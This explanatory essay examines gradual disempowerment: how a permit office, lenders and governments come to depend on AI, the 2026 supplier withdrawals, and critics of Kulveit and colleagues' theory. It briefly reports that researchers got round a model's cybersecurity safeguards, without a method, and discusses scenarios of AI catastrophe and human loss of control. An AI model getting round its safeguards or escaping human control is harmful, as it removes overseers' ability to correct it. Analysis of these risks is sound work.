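The trial goes well, and the city lets the system approve most applications. Over the next three years, six checkers retire and the city doesn't replace them. It also closes its 18-month training course because it expects to need few new checkers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Organisations and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect software to take it over, and the resulting skill shortage makes automation more necessary. A city could therefore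 close its course well before any system can handle difficult applications.

The office then changes its procedures to suit the system. Builders submit a data file instead of drawings, and the council promises a decision in two days instead of six weeks. Checkers can't easily read the file without the software, and if the office went back to working by hand, it would immediately start missing the two-day deadline.

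Quick decisions attract more applications. Builders who used to submit one for a whole project start submitting one for every change, and the total rises to 300 a day. Rehiring the six retired checkers would no longer be enough, because the original 12 could do only 40% of the work and the office would now need 30. The claims office that cut its staff to four was in a better position because its workload hadn't grown. Robodebt, by contrast, had more cases from the start than officers could have reviewed by hand.

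By now the supplier holds three years of decisions, the settings that staff adjusted after each mistake, and the connections to the city's land records. The city may own all this data and still be unable to use it elsewhere, for example because an export might list every decision but leave out the reasons.

The order can vary, and an office that buys a ready-made service may hand over its data on the first day. But nobody decides that the city should be unable to review its own building permits. To keep that ability, the council would have to ask, each time it approved a change, how the office could undo it.

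### Why competition makes it hard to hold back

Companies may automate decisions even if they would all prefer to keep people deciding. Suppose two mortgage lenders have staff who decide every application, and each lender earns $10 million a year. Their profits depend on what both of them do:

| | Lender B keeps its staff | Lender B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Lender A keeps its staff | A earns $10m, B earns $10m | A earns $4m, B earns $14m |
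| Lender A automates | A earns $14m, B earns $4m | A earns $8m, B earns $8m |

Lenders A and B each earn more by automating, whatever the other does. So both automate and earn $8 million each, although each would have earned $10 million if neither had. A rule that made every lender keep its staff would leave both better off.

The result depends on how much automation cuts costs. If it cut them so much that both lenders earned $12 million, they would have no reason to regret automating, and borrowers might get cheaper loans in either case. Competitive pressure to automate therefore doesn't show that automating is a mistake. The pressure is more worrying when it leads to harm that doesn't appear in this year's profits, as when a lender loses the ability to leave its supplier.

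Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures in the same direction. An expert takes years to train, while a company can copy software for the price of the computing power. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety rules, which have few equivalents for AI. Governments may automate because they fear falling behind rival states.

A permit office has no competitors, but a tight budget can have an effect similar to competition. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and become less able to exercise it each time they bypass it. This is an argument about a possible world in 2049 rather than a finding.

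Kulveit and colleagues also predict that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage. That seems likely where customers care mostly about price and speed, but less likely where they will pay extra for a person's judgement or where the law requires it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

An organisation can also lose a system it wanted to keep. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a more restricted version, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

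The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order didn't apply.

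Users could still switch to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. That was easy for someone using a chat window, but harder for a company whose software used Fable 5 automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that companies look for the model in their internal tools, sales platforms and customer services, and check what their software did when it couldn't reach the model. Some software adopts the newest model automatically, so a company could have been relying on Fable 5 without anyone choosing it.

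Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the order. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks prompts linked to the reported technique and sends them to Opus 4.8. According to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026), subscribers on several plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Mythos 5 remained available only to a limited number of vetted American organisations.

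The suspension was probably much less disruptive than it could have been, because nobody had used Fable 5 for more than three days. Few organisations could have cut staff or rebuilt their procedures around it in that time. The same order against a model they had used for two years would have been far more serious, and a contract promising continued service wouldn't have helped, because the supplier had to obey the order.

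### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

Suppliers can also withdraw by choice. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, offers models from several companies. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for, and OpenAI would supply no new models in the meantime.

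Developers would still have been able to use OpenAI's models by connecting Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts, going through a cloud service such as Microsoft Azure, or installing OpenAI's extensions alongside Cursor, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. But the newsletter Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that some of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor itself supplies, so a developer using her own account would have lost those features.

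Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. The plan was therefore a fairly small threat to the company, though that 5% could have included nearly all of some developers' work.

OpenAI extended access past the deadline instead of ending it, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the product Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the agreement gives OpenAI stronger protections over how others use its models and their output. Neither company published the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell which conceded more. Having other suppliers probably strengthened Cursor's position. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, a co-founder of Anthropic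 said his company would keep adding computing power for Claude models in Cursor.

### Routine retirements

AI companies regularly retire old models, and their customers then have to move to new ones. This is a more common reason for withdrawal than governments or feuds. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from the service that other companies' software uses to access its models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that software requesting one of these models after 11 December will get an error message. Versions that customers have trained further on their own examples stop working the same day. Moving from GPT-5 mini to OpenAI's recommended replacement quadruples the price of input and raises the price of output by 150%, although a cheaper model may be good enough for simple work.

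Google handled some retirements differently, setting 1 December as the date to start redirecting requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Customers' software keeps working, but its answers, speed and cost may change. An error message could be safer for a permit office because staff would notice it immediately, whereas a replacement model might approve more unsafe buildings for weeks before anyone compared the figures.

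### What happens if institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve AI systems seizing power suddenly or people misusing them. Gradual disempowerment requires neither. The argument consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
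2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's labour and thinking.
3. If they need people less, both influences will weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect each other, so a failure in one can spread to the others.
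6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens to them, possibly not even enough to survive.

Reasonable evidence suggests that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, and they need officials and soldiers, who may refuse orders. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites a study by Aidt and Jensen, who found that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 as the threat of revolution rose. This suggests rulers share power when they feel threatened, although the correlation doesn't rule out other causes, such as changing beliefs about who deserved a vote.

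Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Their governments need less tax from citizens and tend to answer to them less. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It also claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for those two countries, since both are fairly rich. They better illustrate how a state can provide for people while giving them little say. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the oil money arrives.

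The rest of the argument is a forecast. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may be able to do the new work as well. Nobody has observed how a government behaves when its economy doesn't need human labour.

People could still vote but lose influence if the politicians they elect ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people remain comfortable but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

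The claim that such a loss would be permanent is the hardest to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. The permit office could still recover its independence, though it might need three years.

### Criticisms and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, makes the most detailed case against the theory. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but the income goes to the owners of the companies and computers, who are human. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. A few people would therefore probably become extremely powerful, which is a different danger from everyone losing power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most important states, and they could presumably agree not to give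 up control. The notes include a guess that universal disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't share its makers' aims, assuming that developers have learned to make AI do what they intend.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep their wealth through ownership or redistribution, but argue that wealth doesn't guarantee control, because AI systems could make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to oversee. In an online discussion of similar objections, one co-author added that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that a chief executive who ends a harmful practice doesn't stop competitors from continuing it.

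The critics seem right that the paper doesn't show how the very powerful would lose their power. But for someone who depends on a welfare office, it may make little difference whether control passes to machines or to a few thousand owners. The concentration of power the critics predict would be a serious loss for nearly everyone but those owners.

The notes also argue that handing decisions to AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The permit office's experience casts doubt on the second point. A slow change gives people time to notice a problem, but going back gets harder every year.

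The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out conflict, and that they include forces that make the danger grow but hardly any that slow it down. He argues that people act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing work could therefore cause strikes, new laws or worse long before AI had replaced most workers, though he doesn't claim that this reaction would be peaceful.

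Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But many countries eventually restricted smoking, so the example also fits Jedlička's view. The large majorities who want governments to keep AI under human control might also resist the process.

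*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so protection against this kind of disempowerment has to be political. That protection depends on whether votes still influence a government that no longer needs voters for anything else. The history of oil states is a reason for concern, though Norway gives some hope because it has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth.

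### Keeping people who can do the work

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. A single organisation has a much easier problem, because it can decide in advance how it would manage without a system.

One measure is to keep a minimum number of trained staff. Suppose 60 of the permit office's 300 daily applications are urgent, such as repairs to an unsafe wall. Its six remaining checkers could decide those by hand and let the other 240 wait. The office would have to pay six salaries even in years when the system works well, so these posts are an obvious target for cuts when money is short. The minimum also has to grow with the workload. If applications doubled to 600 a day, six checkers could handle only half of the urgent ones.

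Checkers with nothing to check would gradually lose their skills, so the office could have them decide a fixed share of applications themselves. One in ten, chosen at random, would give them 30 a day, half of what the six checkers can handle. Those applicants would probably wait longer, which is hard to justify to them, though random selection at least spreads the burden fairly. The measure fails if the checkers see the system's recommendation first. It also fails if they need the system's software to open the file, because they couldn't do the same work in an outage.

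Regular drills can reveal problems of that kind. If the office switched the system off for one day every three months, about 960 applications a year would wait an extra day or so. That is a small delay to accept in order to discover that nobody can open the files. But staff who know the date may finish their pending work beforehand, and a one-day drill reveals little about how the office would cope with a long interruption. Fable 5 was unavailable for 12 weekdays. An outage of that length would leave the permit office with 2,880 applications waiting, even if the checkers kept up with all the urgent ones.

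### Keeping a choice of supplier

A second supplier would have helped in most of the withdrawals of 2026. Cursor could offer its users other companies' models, and a business that lost Fable 5 could have moved its work to another laboratory's model. For this to work, an organisation has to pay for two services, or at least keep a second one ready, and test every important change on both. Otherwise it may find when it switches that instructions written for one model work badly on the other.

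This protection fails when both suppliers have the same weakness. They might rent computers from the same cloud company or sell the same underlying model under different names. The US order named two models from one company, but a broader order could have disabled every American supplier's best models at once. TecAdmin recommends running an open model on one's own server, since no supplier can retire it. That requires equipment and people to maintain it, and the model may be less capable. Any of these choices would make the permit office less dependent on one company, but it would still need AI to get through 300 applications a day.

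The law requires some organisations to plan how they would leave a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. For technology services that support critical or important functions, a firm must have a written exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier continues to provide the service.

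Tests and planning take staff time, and suppliers may charge more for these terms. A transition period suits a dispute like the one over Cursor, in which OpenAI could keep supplying its models while the parties talked. It would have helped Fable 5's customers little, because a government order overrides a contract. A plan that seems adequate can also fail because the chosen replacement has no spare capacity, especially if many banks leave the same supplier in the same week. DORA doesn't cover permit or welfare offices, but they could put similar terms in their contracts.

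### Authority that expires, and a person the public can reach

A council can set a system's authority to approve permits to expire after two years. Somebody then has to justify extending it, whereas authority with no expiry date lasts until somebody makes the effort to withdraw it. The council could require the results of the latest drill as part of the evidence for an extension. The reviews take time, and a supplier may want a higher price for a contract that could end so soon.

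Expiry dates work only while the council has a real alternative. If the office can no longer handle its applications by hand, the council will renew the system's authority whatever the evidence shows. Renewal can also become a habit. The US Congress created Section 702, a foreign surveillance power, in 2008 with an expiry date, then renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024, although it changed some of the rules.

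Most of these measures protect the organisation, and the public benefits only indirectly. A homeowner can't take her application to another city's permit office, so she needs a guaranteed way to reach a person who can open her file and change the result. If 5% of the 300 daily applicants asked to reach such a person and each case took 40 minutes, the office would need ten hours of staff time a day, slightly more than one full-time post.

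The guarantee is worth little if the person who answers can only read out what the screen shows, or if most callers give up waiting. A well-run service could also help the office. If 15 homeowners called in one morning about the same strange refusal, the staff would know something was wrong long before the next drill.
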